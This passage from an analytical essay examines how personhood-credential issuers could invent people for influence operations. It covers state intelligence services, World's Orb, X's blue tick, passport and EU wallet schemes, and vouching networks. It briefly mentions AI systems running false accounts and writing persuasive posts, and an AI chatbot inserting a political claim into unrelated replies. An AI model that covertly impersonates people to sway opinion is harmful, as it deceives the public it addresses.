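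In 2022 Bellingcat exposed another GRU agent, who had lived in Italy as a jewellery designer called Maria Adela. Her Russian passport number was in the same range as those of other GRU officers.

An issuer that checked these passports would have accepted them. Each officer could have obtained one credential in the false name and another in their real name, so the state could have exceeded the one-per-person limit without interfering with the credential software. Buterin warns that a hostile government could print identities for online manipulation, and governments already issue false identities.

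A real officer normally uses each assumed identity. The known cases involve tens or hundreds of identities, and in none of them did a state create thousands with nobody behind them to sway a debate. This is partly because a passport has been of little use without someone to travel on it. A state could use a personhood credential immediately without a real holder, because an AI system can run the account.

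Bellingcat caught the Russian officers using passport numbers, issue dates, gaps in personal history and leaked databases. Because personhood credentials are private, a false commitment on the list in Ines's scheme would give investigators none of these clues, unless the state had first entered the invented person in the population register, where a leak might reveal the fraud.

### Covert operations by democracies abroad

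South Korea was a democracy when its intelligence service posed as members of the public, and other democracies have done the same to foreign audiences. In 2022 Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory described covert pro-Western campaigns that had run for almost five years before Twitter and Meta removed them. Meta linked the accounts on its platforms to people associated with the US military. The campaigns promoted American interests in Central Asia and the Middle East, and some accounts used invented faces. The researchers saw little effect. Most posts received no more than a handful of likes or reposts, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers.

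In June 2024 Reuters reported that the US military had run at least 300 accounts on X in a separate operation. Many of them posed as Filipinos and attacked the quality of China's Sinovac vaccine during the pandemic. The campaign began in 2020 under President Trump and continued into 2021 under President Biden, until the White House stopped it.

An American credential would have been little help in either case, because the accounts had to pass as local people. A state can most easily produce false credentials of its own citizens, so its false credentials are most useful at home. That would change if foreign services accepted them without showing which country had issued them.

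The American operations also suggest that an elected government may refrain from covert persuasion at home and still practise it elsewhere. Anyone assessing a state issuer should therefore check whether the law bars its intelligence services from influencing their own public, and whether that law is enforced. South Korea's intelligence service tried to influence its own public even though the law already forbade it.

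### Whether a state needs false credentials

A reasonable objection to this whole concern is that a state can order its employees to post. All three states did so, on a scale that would make 10,000 false credentials unimportant. If a government with a million employees can have a million genuine accounts on every service, forging more credentials would bring legal and political risk for little gain.

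The reply is correct about volume, but a one-per-person limit would make the method less convenient. The NIS's 70 officers and 3,500 civilians could have held at most about 3,570 accounts on each site, and an officer who used her credential for a false persona could not also have joined that site as herself. If the site found the persona and banned the credential, she would permanently lose access to it. Employees might use their credentials this way under orders, but they would have a personal reason to object.

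Large workforces are also more likely to leak. Suppose each of the 3,500 civilians had a 1-in-1,000 chance of talking to a journalist in a given year. The chance that none of them would talk is 0.999³⁵⁰⁰, or about 3%. An AI operation with five people and the same individual risk would have a 99.5% chance of staying secret for the year. The real chances are unknown, and they aren't independent, because loyalty or fear can keep a whole staff quiet. But a fellow agent's tip exposed the NIS, and a former paid commenter later revealed that the operation went back to 2008.

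Employees also make it easier to prosecute whoever gave the order. In the army commander's case, the Supreme Court found that the soldiers had discretion and a duty of political neutrality, so ordering them to post was forcing them to act outside their duties. If a script created the credentials and an AI system wrote the posts, fewer such subordinates would be involved, and prosecutors would have fewer witnesses.

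False credentials therefore help a state mainly by making its operation easier to hide and letting each employee run more accounts. These advantages matter most to governments whose staff might refuse to take part or might reveal the operation. China and Vietnam need them less, because they can employ many loyal people and remove much of what critics write. A democracy with a divided civil service and an independent press has more to gain from an operation that needs only a few people, but it also risks more if they get caught.

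### The case that credentials stop foreign operations

Supporters of state credentials can argue that the scheme would still do more good than harm, because it would hinder foreign influence operations most. A foreign agency can't order another country's citizens to post, and it can't enrol invented people at that country's office, so it would have to rent or steal credentials.

South Korea's experience gives this argument limited support. Tech Wire Asia's *SKorea accuses NKorea of identity thefts* reports that in June 2010 the NIS said North Koreans were registering on South Korean sites with stolen identity numbers to deny that their country had sunk the warship Cheonan. The real-name rule was in force at the time and had not kept them out. The Register's *NORKS build TROLL ARMY to tear down S Korean surfers* (2013) reports the Police Policy Institute's claim that the North had 200 agents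 posting on southern portals under assumed identities.

Both claims came from South Korean security bodies. The NIS in particular had a reason to emphasize the threat, since it was running its own comment teams at the time and later defended them as a response to North Korean cyberwarfare. The claim about stolen numbers is still plausible, because anyone who had a number could type it into a web form. A credential that required people to enrol in person would be harder to steal in bulk.

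*Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026) examined two decades of comments in South Korea and flagged accounts that behaved like foreign trolls. An average of 34 such accounts appeared each week within 30 days of a major election, compared with 23 a week at other times. That is about 300 accounts over the 60 days around an election. About 4,800 ordinary accounts also appeared in an average election week, so roughly one newcomer in 140 was a suspected troll.

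Newstapa counted 658 NIS accounts on Twitter alone. The two figures cover different platforms and years, and the study's method may miss foreign accounts that imitate local users well. Still, they give no reason to assume that foreign operations were much larger than the domestic one. A credential scheme that blocked every suspected foreign account would not have stopped the 3,500 citizens the NIS paid, and would have left the NIS with fewer rivals.

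## When the issuer is a company or a platform

Unlike a government, a company can't order civil servants to post online, and it can't print passports for people who don't exist. Its customers can also leave. But voters don't elect its managers, and it may want to sway public opinion, for example to get a lenient law on digital identity. World is the largest private issuer that tries to give each person only one credential, so it is the best case to study.

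### How World decides who counts as a person

Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, builds the Orb (World's iris scanner) and most of the project's software. The World Foundation, a separate nonprofit, oversees the project and approves which Orbs may enrol people.

According to Tools for Humanity, the Orb deletes its iris images after enrolment, and the person's phone keeps an encrypted copy. World splits each iris code into fragments and uses multi-party computation, so several computers can together compare a new code with the old ones without any of them holding a complete code.

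World changed its credential in April 2026. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that the old version tied a credential to one device. Version 4.0 gives holders an account that works on several devices and that they can recover after losing a phone. Each check produces a nullifier, a single-use code for one service. The project's public source code, Worldcoin's *world-id-protocol*, includes servers that help compute these nullifiers without seeing what the holder submits. Someone who forced Ines to reveal her secret should therefore still need the servers' help to list all her accounts.

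World accepts approvals from the Orbs listed in its Orb Registry, so anyone who can add to that list could create false credentials. WorldDAO's *Hardware*, a chapter from a copy of the project's older white paper, acknowledges that if someone added a fraudulent key to the registry, generating fake World IDs would be "straightforward". Only audits and searches for odd patterns would reveal the fakes.

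The white paper proposes several checks. An auditor could visit an Orb's stated location to confirm that the machine exists and that its key is in the registry. World could also pay randomly chosen credential holders to scan again at a different Orb, which invented people can't do. If 30% of holders normally accept such an offer, only about 15% would turn up from an Orb where half the credentials belong to invented people.

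These checks would work well against a crooked operator or manufacturer, but less well against the Foundation, which decides which Orbs are in the registry and might also choose whom to invite. WorldDAO lists the Foundation among the remaining risks because the Foundation could sign malicious software for the Orbs. When the project wrote this document, third parties were already auditing World's operations, but public data on each Orb was still to come.

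World's product chief, Tiago Sada, told Nusca's newsletter in October 2026 that "everything is open source and auditable". Tools for Humanity's *About the Orb* says only that "much of" the Orb is open source. The white paper argues for keeping some parts secret, such as the software that detects fake eyes, because publishing them would help attackers. Publishing code also doesn't prove that an Orb runs it. To check this, outsiders need reproducible builds, which let them compile the published code and compare the result with the program on the device.

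In 2023 the company's leaders told Fortune that decisions would pass to a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose members govern by voting. Tools for Humanity has since transferred the Orb's patents, the core software and the brand to the Foundation, according to World DAO. The community can make recommendations, and Biometric Update reports that the Foundation's board must use its "best efforts" to carry them out, subject to the directors' legal duties. This gives members some say over policy, but it wouldn't stop someone with access to the registry from misusing it, since that person could act without a vote.

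Much therefore depends on a small number of staff. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Business Insider, says that Tools for Humanity, which had more than 500 employees, began layoffs in June. Its heads of information security and of legal affairs and privacy had already left. The report does not connect the departures to misuse of credentials, and a former employee blamed some of them on culture and management. But Adler and colleagues warn that an honest issuer can become less trustworthy when its staff changes, and people in those two jobs would be among the most likely to object to false credentials.

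### How many people, by whose count

World had verified 12.35 million people by late April 2025. It reported 17,827,388 at the end of that year, according to Larkin and DiResta. The latest figure, from April 2026, is about 17.9 million. Growth clearly slowed, from about 680,000 people a month over the rest of 2025 to about 20,000 a month in early 2026, even allowing for rounding in the latest figure. World's original goal was a billion people.

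The company also publishes a larger number that includes unverified users. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* reports that a World account announced 26.1 million "confirmed" World IDs in April 2025. About 13.75 million of them belonged to users who had never visited an Orb. At the end of 2025, World counted nearly 38 million users, fewer than half of them verified.

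Humanity Protocol, a Hong Kong company that identifies people by their palms, had a much wider gap. A user first photographs a palm with a phone and later has its veins scanned with an infrared camera. Larkin and DiResta report that the company claimed more than eight million "Human IDs". In leaked audio from June 2025, its founder, Terence Kwok, said that nine million IDs had been created, that quite a lot were bots, and that the number of people verified was "approaching a million". Kwok later confirmed to the news site DL News that just under one million were verifiably human.

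Larkin and DiResta calculate that nearly 88% of the network could be bots, an upper limit because some of those users may be real people who never finished the checks. Both cases show that a private issuer has reasons to announce the biggest number it can defend, since services want a credential that many people hold and investors like growth, but neither shows that a company forged verified credentials. To find false credentials by comparing the number issued with the number of people scanned, an outsider would need both figures from someone other than the issuer.

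### What World's credential opens

An issuer's influence depends on where its credential is accepted, and World's is accepted mainly in places where people don't debate politics. Axios lists Zoom, the signature service DocuSign, Tinder, the login company Okta, and a kit for reserving concert tickets for verified people. But Reddit and Discord communities can use it too. Biometric Update reports Sada's figure of 150 million uses by April 2026, or about eight per holder.

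In October 2026 World launched a package for banks and financial firms. It combines the World ID app, the Zoom check and a tool for AI agents. Abrams (2026), in *World launches World ID suite for banks*, notes that World named Bain Capital and the fund manager VanEck among its design partners, but did not name any bank that uses the product. The firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees, who may find it hard to refuse a scan that their employer wants.

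A false credential would be harder to use on Zoom than on a forum. Zoom's check compares a signed photograph from enrolment, a live scan on the participant's device, and the video other participants see. To place one fake participant in one meeting, a dishonest issuer would have to sign a picture of an invented face and then get a deepfake past the live scan.

World's tool for agents lets a person delegate their proofs to an AI agent, which presents them to websites. This could give World more influence. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports World's argument that sites may block agents that can't show a person is behind them. If they do, false credentials would become more valuable. In *The Orb's Eye*, Annett, Keagle and Giordano (2025) warn that a hostile actor who controlled delegated agents could run influence campaigns through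 them. They recommend allowing only pre-approved agents that outsiders can audit, but an issuer could also abuse the power to approve agents.

As in Ines's scheme, a website needs no permission to accept the credential, according to WorldDAO, and services can run their own servers instead of relying on the Foundation's.

### Sam Altman's two companies

Sam Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity and is the chief executive of OpenAI. He gave the opening pitch at World's launch event in April 2026, and OpenAI's online forum has hosted a talk by Alex Blania, World's other best-known founder. Altman therefore has a leading role in both a company whose AI models can imitate people and a project that certifies who is real.

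The overlap would add little to a covert campaign. A dishonest World could write its posts with any company's model or with a free one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a free model could be trained to persuade as well as a much larger commercial one. OpenAI can't create a World ID without help from someone with access to the Orb Registry or the Orbs' software. Altman's job at OpenAI gives him no authority over those people, though his standing as a founder of Tools for Humanity might. Unlinkable pseudonymity should also keep the two companies from tracing Ines's forum posts by pooling their records.

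The overlap matters more if OpenAI's products make World's credential necessary. Quartz reported that OpenAI was considering a social network that would keep bots out, possibly with the Orb or Apple's Face ID. Face ID shows that a phone's owner is present, but doesn't stop one person from using several phones. If the network accepted only the Orb, World would decide who could join, OpenAI would decide whose posts people saw, and Altman would have a leading role in both decisions.

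OpenAI could also build World's proof into its own agents while its rivals' agents lacked it. So far, World hasn't favored OpenAI's agents in this way. Unchained reports that World's agent tool supports both OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. World used an OpenAI agent as an example in October 2026 but announced no partnership.

The two companies are legally separate, and World's documents give the Foundation control of the patents and the registry. But neither company appears to have published a rule that keeps Altman out of decisions at one company that would benefit the other, or that limits the staff and data they can share. Anyone assessing World could reasonably ask for such a rule before a large platform adopts the credential.

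### What regulators have acted on

Regulators have been the most active outside check on World. Biometric Update lists bans or enforcement in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea. Larkin and DiResta also cite disputes in Thailand and the Philippines, and report that Colombia ordered the "immediate and permanent closure" of World's operations there.

These cases were about personal data, and none involved an accusation that World tried to influence opinion. Colombia found that World had violated its data protection law. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner objected in 2024 that World collected face and iris images it didn't need and kept them too long. In January 2025 Brazil's authority barred the company from paying people for scans, because the money could undermine their free consent. That May a Kenyan court ordered the deletion of biometric data collected in the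 country.

Data protection law probably wouldn't cover false credentials, because it protects people whose data someone has misused. An invented person has no data to misuse and can't complain. Closing the Orbs in one country wouldn't help either, since a company could create false credentials from anywhere.

The orders may still restrain World indirectly. Investigations let officials examine equipment and records, and a company that expects more investigations has a reason to keep honest records. But an order to delete iris codes could weaken the limit of one credential per person. World uses the codes to recognise people who try to enrol again, so if it deleted them but left the credentials working, people whose codes were deleted could get a second credential.

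The sanctions haven't stopped Zoom, DocuSign and others from working with World. These partners are buying proof that someone is human, and a breach of privacy law doesn't make that proof less reliable. But the proof would become worthless if thousands of credentials were found to be false. A private issuer caught issuing them could therefore lose much more than World has so far.

### X's checkmark

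A platform can issue a verification mark, rank posts by it and run AI accounts, all on the same site. X is the clearest example, although its blue tick is not a personhood credential.

Twitter introduced the tick in 2009 to show that a well-known person's account was really theirs. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, Twitter began selling the tick. Within days, an account with a tick posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free, and Twitter suspended sales for about a month.

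In April 2023 Twitter removed the old ticks from people who hadn't paid, then gave some back without being asked. The novelist Stephen King got one and said publicly that he hadn't subscribed. Ticks also appeared on the accounts of dead celebrities, including the chef Anthony Bourdain, with a label stating that the holder had subscribed and verified a phone number. These may be the closest known example of a private issuer knowingly giving out false credentials. Twitter did it openly, and nothing suggests that it wanted to sway opinion. It could do this easily because a platform displays its own badges and can put one on any account.

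In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It found that X's blue tick deceived users, because anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account. The Act doesn't oblige platforms to verify their users, but it forbids them to claim falsely that they have. The Commission also found X's public archive of advertisements inadequate and objected to the obstacles X created for researchers seeking public data.

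The finding about researchers is more relevant to influence than any of the orders against World, because outsiders need access to posts to look for coordinated accounts. In January 2026 the Commission extended a separate investigation of X's recommendation system to cover X's planned switch to a system based on Grok, the chatbot made by its parent company, xAI. In February X asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine.

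### Why a platform has little use for false credentials

The owner of Ines's forum could add 10,000 invented members to its database in an afternoon. The owner would need no secrets, proofs or nullifiers, because the owner runs the software that would otherwise reject those members. Requiring a credential from an outside issuer wouldn't prevent this, because Ines sees a badge that the forum displays. Unless she can check the proof behind it herself, she has to trust the owner.

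The owner would seldom need to go even that far, since it can change what people see by changing the ranking. Suppose a social network has a million daily readers who each see 50 political posts, and half of those 50 million views go to posts in favour of a planned law. Raising that share to 55% would give those posts another 2.5 million views a day. To match that, 10,000 false accounts would each have to attract 250 views a day. Most posts in the covert American campaigns got no more than a handful of likes or reposts.

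Ranking can also change opinions, though the evidence is mixed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed moved people's views in a conservative direction on some subjects, including the war in Ukraine, but didn't change which party they identified with. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following the accounts the algorithm had led them to. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found that replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one had no significant effect on political attitudes. None of these studies shows that a company tuned its feed to produce a political result.

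Ranking is also harder to expose, because the posts are real people's own opinions and investigators have no fake accounts to find. Each reader sees a different feed and can't tell what the system left out. By contrast, Grok posts openly under its own name, so when it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies on X in May 2025, users noticed within a day. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions.

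However, if almost no users favour a proposal, a platform has few genuine posts to boost, and invented supporters would make up the shortfall. It could also use invented supporters to get round a regulator that had started to audit its ranking.

A platform would have more reason to issue false credentials if other websites accepted its credentials. It doesn't control the ranking in a newspaper's comment section or on a petition site, so false credentials would be as useful to it there as to any other issuer. Many sites already let people sign in with a Google or Facebook account, and a platform that added proof of personhood to such a login could become an issuer for much of the web.

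## When credentials from many issuers are accepted

If a service relies on a single issuer, whether a state or a company, and that issuer cheats, the service can only keep accepting the issuer's credentials or lock out everyone who holds one. The main remedy Adler and colleagues propose is to have several issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential. People could then hold a few credentials each, and no issuer would be indispensable.

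This proposal avoids two extremes. If issuers gave out unlimited credentials, none of them would have much power, but a forum couldn't use the credentials to count people. If one issuer served everyone, the forum could count people, but anyone who distrusted the issuer would have to accept it or stay out. A sole issuer might also keep more data on its holders, because someone who lost a phone couldn't get a new credential elsewhere, and the issuer would need to know which old one to cancel before replacing it.

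When a service accepts credentials from several issuers, it can drop a dishonest one and lock out fewer people. Suppose 17 million people hold a state's credential, and 12 million of them also have one from a bank or a nonprofit. A forum that accepts all of these could drop the state's credential and lock out 5 million people instead of 17 million. This makes a threat to drop the issuer more believable, so the issuer can expect to lose more if its dishonesty is exposed.

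### What each extra issuer costs

A service that accepts k issuers and allows one account per credential lets each person open up to k accounts. Adler and colleagues accept this, since three accounts per person do far less harm than 100. But accepting k issuers also gives each of them the power to create false credentials.

If each issuer independently had a 1% chance of issuing false credentials in any year, whether on its leaders' orders or through a corrupt employee, the chance that at least one of k issuers did so would be 1 − 0.99ᵏ. That is 3% for three issuers, 10% for ten and 76% for 140. The true chances are unknown and surely differ between issuers, but the risk grows with each issuer accepted.

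False credentials harm everyone on a service that accepts them. Ines may have enrolled with an honest issuer, but she still reads forum comments from people whom another issuer invented. *Identity and Personhood*, a chapter by the Plurality project on digital democracy, argues that a corrupted institution harms only those who rely on it. That is true when an issuer cancels a holder's credential, but not when it issues false ones.

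Accepting more issuers makes each one less dominant. In the worked example, the single issuer ran 10,000 of the 15,000 remaining false accounts, or 67%. If three issuers each ran 10,000 and outsiders still ran 5,000, there would be 35,000 false accounts, and each issuer would run 29% of them. Outsiders would probably run more than 5,000, because each person would have three credentials to rent out. On a political forum, the issuers' accounts might argue with one another, but a petition site would count every account's signature.

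A service can reduce the risk by requiring credentials from two issuers. The table compares this rule with the simpler ones, assuming that each issuer has a 1% chance of cheating and enrols 80% of people, independently of the others.

| Rule | Accounts one person can open | Chance that enough issuers cheat to invent people | Share of people who can join |
|---|---|---|---|
| One issuer only | 1 | 1% | 80% |
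| Any one of three issuers | 3 | 3% | 99% |
| Any two of three issuers | 1 | 0.03% | 90% |

Under the last rule, a single dishonest issuer would keep a much smaller advantage, because it could still invent one credential for each account but would have to rent the other. At the earlier example's price of $3.60 per credential, 10,000 accounts would cost it $36,000 in rent instead of nothing, while a rival with no credentials of its own would pay $72,000.

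The rule excludes some people. In this example, one person in ten couldn't join, and the real share would probably be higher because people who lack one document often lack others. The issuers also may not be independent. A government that controls two of the three could order both to cheat.

### Credentials derived from passports

Passports look like a ready-made system with many issuers. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets the standard for passports with electronic chips. According to its *ePassport basics*, more than 140 states and other bodies, such as the United Nations, issue these passports, and over a billion are in circulation. Adler and colleagues note that third parties can build privacy-preserving credentials on top of this standard.

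Suppose Ines's forum accepts any country's passport. Her app reads the chip, which holds the details from the photo page and her country's digital signature on them. The app then makes a zero-knowledge proof that a country on the forum's list signed the data, without revealing the data. It also computes a nullifier, which stops her from opening a second account with the same passport.

Unlike a border officer, the forum doesn't check a passport booklet or a face, so a state can invent a citizen just by signing a made-up name, birth date and photograph. Russia had to produce physical passports for the agents it sent abroad under false names, but a script could sign 10,000 files for a forum in minutes.

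A forum that accepts every country's chip trusts every state not to invent citizens. A state with 100,000 people could create as many fake accounts as one with 100 million. The forum could compare the number of accounts from each country with that country's population, but only if the proofs revealed each holder's country, which would make holders from small countries easier to identify.

The forum may also have to trust everyone who reads the passport chips. Border authorities copy the signed data file whenever they check a traveller's chip. A state with 10 million visitors a year could use their files to open accounts that serve its interests, and the visitors would find out only if they tried to enrol. A scheme can prevent this by requiring the chip to respond to a fresh challenge using a key that never leaves it, but the passport standard makes this feature optional.

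If the app computes nullifiers from passport data, the state that issued the passport can compute them too and track its citizens. The usual solution is for another body to check the passport once and record a commitment to a secret that Ines chose. The forum must then trust that body as well as the states.

Passports limit duplicate accounts even when a service accepts many issuers. Nearly everyone has only one, apart from people with dual nationality or a second passport for frequent travel, so accepting 140 countries doesn't give each person 140 accounts. Adler and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement, in which issuers serve separate groups of people, as a way for services to limit duplicates. But it makes each issuer irreplaceable to the people it serves, which having multiple issuers was meant to prevent. If the forum dropped Ines's country for inventing citizens, she would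 have no other passport to use. Issuers that serve overlapping groups can be replaced, but they let people open several accounts.

### What the passport directory can and can't check

Checking a passport requires knowing which keys belong to which state. Each state uses a root key to approve the signing keys for its passports. ICAO describes it as best practice to use each signing key for at most three months or 100,000 documents, whichever comes first.

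With so many issuers, exchanging all these keys directly between states would be slow and prone to error. In 2007 ICAO set up the Public Key Directory, where states upload certificates for their signing keys and lists of keys they have cancelled. ICAO checks each upload against the state's root key before publishing it. The directory had 110 participants in June 2026, according to ICAO (2026). Participants join voluntarily, pay a fee, and supply the 15 members of the directory's board.

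ICAO also publishes a list of root keys received through diplomatic channels, which it signs under the United Nations' own certificate. If someone at ICAO added a false root key under a country's name, services that relied on the list alone would accept invented citizens of that country. States reduce this risk by getting keys from several places. In ICAO's example of how a country might rate root keys, a key is rated green if a known person at an embassy hands it over or if it passes at least two independent cross-checks, though a forum is unlikely to collect keys from an embassy.

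ICAO would gain less by leaving a country out, because other states publish their own lists of root keys in the directory, and Biometric Update's *What to do if certificates for passive authentication fail* points out that ICAO doesn't curate them. Private services face a legal obstacle to using the directory's data because the terms forbid commercial use of the public download, though ICAO's website lists a pilot project to authorise private companies.

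None of these checks covers who received a passport. A green rating shows that a key belongs to the state, so a state that used its key to sign passports for invented citizens would keep the rating. Airways' *ICAO launches new border verification system* reports that the directory stores no traveller data, so it can't compare passports with people. ICAO doesn't cancel keys either, because each state cancels its own. A service could decide on its own to refuse a suspect key if the proofs revealed which key signed each passport. But if that key had signed passports for 10,000 invented citizens and 90,000 real ones, the real ones would lose access too.

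### What happened with web certificates

The closest tested precedent is the system browsers use to check that they have reached the right website. Adler and colleagues cite it as a case study for verifying AI agents. Each site has a certificate from an authority, and browsers come with a list of authorities they accept. Any authority on the list can vouch for any site, just as any state in a passport scheme can vouch for any person, real or invented.

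In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created more than 500 false certificates. One of them covered Google's sites, and somebody used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran, affecting about 300,000 internet addresses. In July DigiNotar discovered the break-in and cancelled the false certificates it found, but it didn't warn the public. The fraud became public in late August, after an Iranian Gmail user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in record of the keys Google's sites used.

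Within days, browser makers began removing DigiNotar from their lists, and in September the company went bankrupt. The removal also affected honest sites. The Dutch government used DigiNotar for many of its online services and had to replace the certificates in a hurry.

Engineers at Google then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs from which nobody can quietly delete an entry. In 2015 Google found that the logs contained a certificate for its own domain that it had never requested. A subsidiary of Symantec, a much larger authority, had issued it. Chrome eventually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates, but phased them out over many months because so many sites used them. Since 2018 Chrome has required proof of logging for all new certificates.

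This record is encouraging because browser makers were willing to remove authorities, even a large one, and public logs exposed misconduct that the authority hadn't reported. But both depended on someone being able to recognise a false certificate, as Google could because it knew which certificates it had requested. An invented person has no real counterpart who would notice a false credential, so a public log could show how many credentials an issuer had created but not which were false.

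The Symantec case includes a close parallel to credentials for invented people. Under pressure from Google, Symantec searched its records and found 2,458 certificates for domain names that nobody had ever registered, so no owner could have complained. Invented people would be even harder to confirm as false, because anyone can look up whether a domain name exists, but no public register lists everyone alive.

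Removing an issuer may also be harder. A handful of browser makers were able to cut off the certificate authority DigiNotar for nearly all internet users at once. Thousands of separate services would accept personhood credentials, and a small forum doesn't have the staff to investigate a state or the influence to put pressure on it. Large platforms or the makers of phone software could take on the browsers' role, but they may be issuers themselves.

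### A global issuer or coordinator

Adler and colleagues suggest a global consortium of governments and organisations to keep an issuer's incentives in line with its users'. Their model is ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses. ICANN makes policy through a council and supporting organisations that represent different interests, takes advice from a committee of governments, and holds public meetings.

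ICANN can use the key that secures the top level of the domain name system only in a filmed ceremony with at least three of seven outside volunteers present. A personhood consortium could copy this rule so that no employee could add a false issuer alone. In 2020 ICANN also blocked a private equity firm from buying the organisation that runs the .org domain, after strong public opposition and a letter from California's attorney general.

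ICANN has been far more reluctant to act against a state. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's internet domains. ICANN refused, saying its mission didn't include punishing countries or restricting access to the internet. This was reasonable for a body that keeps the network running, since revoking .ru would have cut off Russian critics of the war along with everyone else. But a personhood coordinator that reasoned the same way would leave a state on its list even after the state had invented citizens.

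A coordinator willing to remove states could make all of a country's residents count for less on every service that followed its list. Governments would have strong reasons to influence such a body, and if it had a 15-member board like the passport directory's, they would have only 15 people to win over.

ICANN and ICAO are coordinators and do not enrol people themselves. A consortium that enrolled everyone would be the single issuer that Adler and colleagues want to avoid. Shared control would make the consortium harder for one government to seize, but would give less protection against an employee who could add entries, or against governments that agreed to overlook one another's invented citizens. A coordinator that published keys and audit results, and let each service decide which issuers to accept, would probably be safer, although many services would simply accept every issuer on its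 list.

### The European Union's wallets

The EU's effort goes further than the passport directory, because EU law requires countries to recognize each other's credentials. The 27 member states must offer digital identity wallets that hold official documents and support pseudonyms, so a person can use a service without giving their name. Porcelli's token scheme would build a personhood credential on top of the wallet, which is not one by itself.

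The law's deadline for national digital wallets is 24 December 2026, and most countries will miss it. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 EU countries had delivered one. In early December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted a Latvian official who thought practically no country would be on time. The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements, which may be why the two counts differ. Liang's *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet 'd-you'* (2026) reports that Germany's wallet is due on 2 January 2027 with around 40 partners.

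Digital rights groups have warned that the privacy safeguards aren't ready and that the wallets could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

Some platforms will have to accept wallets, even though people can choose whether to use one. According to *eIDAS 2.0*, an unofficial tracker, this is expected to apply to very large platforms from late 2027 wherever they require strong authentication, though the date depends on further rules. A platform would then have to accept wallets from all 27 countries, so a state with half a million residents could vouch for people on the same terms as Germany. A citizen of one country who lives in another might also be entitled to two wallets.

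Mutual recognition makes it harder to remove a dishonest issuer. If someone compromises a wallet's security, the regulation requires the member state that provided the wallet to suspend it, and to withdraw it if the problem isn't fixed within three months. This rule is sensible for a software flaw but of little use if the state itself is cheating.

The EU has already had a similar dispute with browser makers. Heise's *eIDAS* describes how the same legislation pushes browsers to accept a class of EU-approved website certificates, while its introductory text lets browser makers keep their own procedures and criteria for protecting privacy. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, welcomed that addition. A platform that suspected a member state of inventing residents would need similar freedom to refuse that state's wallets. Otherwise, it would have to take its evidence to regulators and keep admitting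 the accounts while they investigated.

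## When there is no central issuer, or people rent out their credentials

In every arrangement described so far, a state, a company or the keeper of a list of approved issuers decides who counts as a person. Several projects have tried to do without such an authority. Their members vouch for one another, solve puzzles at the same time or meet in the same room, so that nobody has the power to add an invented person.

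In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) review identity schemes that have no central issuer. They object that most digital identity systems rely on trusted signatories, such as governments, which leaves open the question "Who verifies the verifier?" Schemes without a central issuer spread that power more widely, but some people still have more say than others over who gets in. As with ordinary issuers, a real, unique person can also let somebody else use their account for pay.

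### Vouching networks

BrightID is an app in which members record connections to people they know. The project designates some trusted groups, called seeds, as the starting point for finding poorly connected accounts. In a common version of this method, trust spreads from the seeds along the connections for a limited number of steps, and the software rejects accounts that receive too little trust.

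Suppose someone invents 200 accounts with only three connections to the main network. Little trust reaches them, so the software rejects them. It would also reject 200 real people in a remote town with only three connections, because the two groups look the same in the data. Whoever picks the seeds therefore influences whose friends the software accepts as real people, perhaps without meaning to. A dishonest seed member can also connect directly to invented accounts and pass trust to them, which makes that member a small issuer.

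To join Proof of Humanity, an applicant submits a video and a deposit, and at least one existing member must vouch for them (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, *Compressed to 0*, 2024). Any member can then challenge the application for several days. An online court called Kleros settles disputes, and a successful challenger takes the deposit. Kleros picks its jurors by lottery, with better odds for people who stake more of its tokens, so wealthy token holders have more say over who counts as a person. AI tools can now fake the video, so the system depends more on vouching and the court.

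### Pseudonym parties

Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, has long advocated gatherings called pseudonym parties. Everyone who wants a credential comes to an announced place at an announced time. The organisers close the doors, and each person gets one token on the way out. Nobody shows a document or gives a name. If several cities hold parties at the same hour, nobody can collect tokens from two.

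The organisers could still hand extra tokens to friends, or report a party that never took place. But outsiders can compare the number of tokens with the number of people who attended. If a video shows 300 people leaving a hall and the organisers issued 340 tokens, 40 of the tokens are false. Outsiders can't check an enrolment office that stays open all year in this way, because no observer sees everyone who enrols. The check depends on reliable observers, though, and a party in a remote town may have none. Organisers also choose the place and the hour, which can exclude people who work shifts or can't travel.

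A campaign could also hire a bus, pay the passengers to attend and collect their tokens afterwards. Ford's later work, listed on bford.info's *Personhood*, addresses a similar problem in elections with TRIP, a 2025 design for registering voters. Each voter gets a real credential and one or more fake ones in a private booth. Only the voter knows which is real, so they can sell a fake one, and the buyer's votes won't count, without the buyer knowing. This works because ballots are secret. It would work less well on Ines's forum, where someone who rents an account can check whether its posts appear.

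### Idena's ceremonies

Idena, a blockchain network whose members all take a test at the same time, is the best-documented attempt to operate without an issuer. It launched in August 2019 and aimed to give each person one account, one vote and an equal share of the rewards it paid in its own cryptocurrency.

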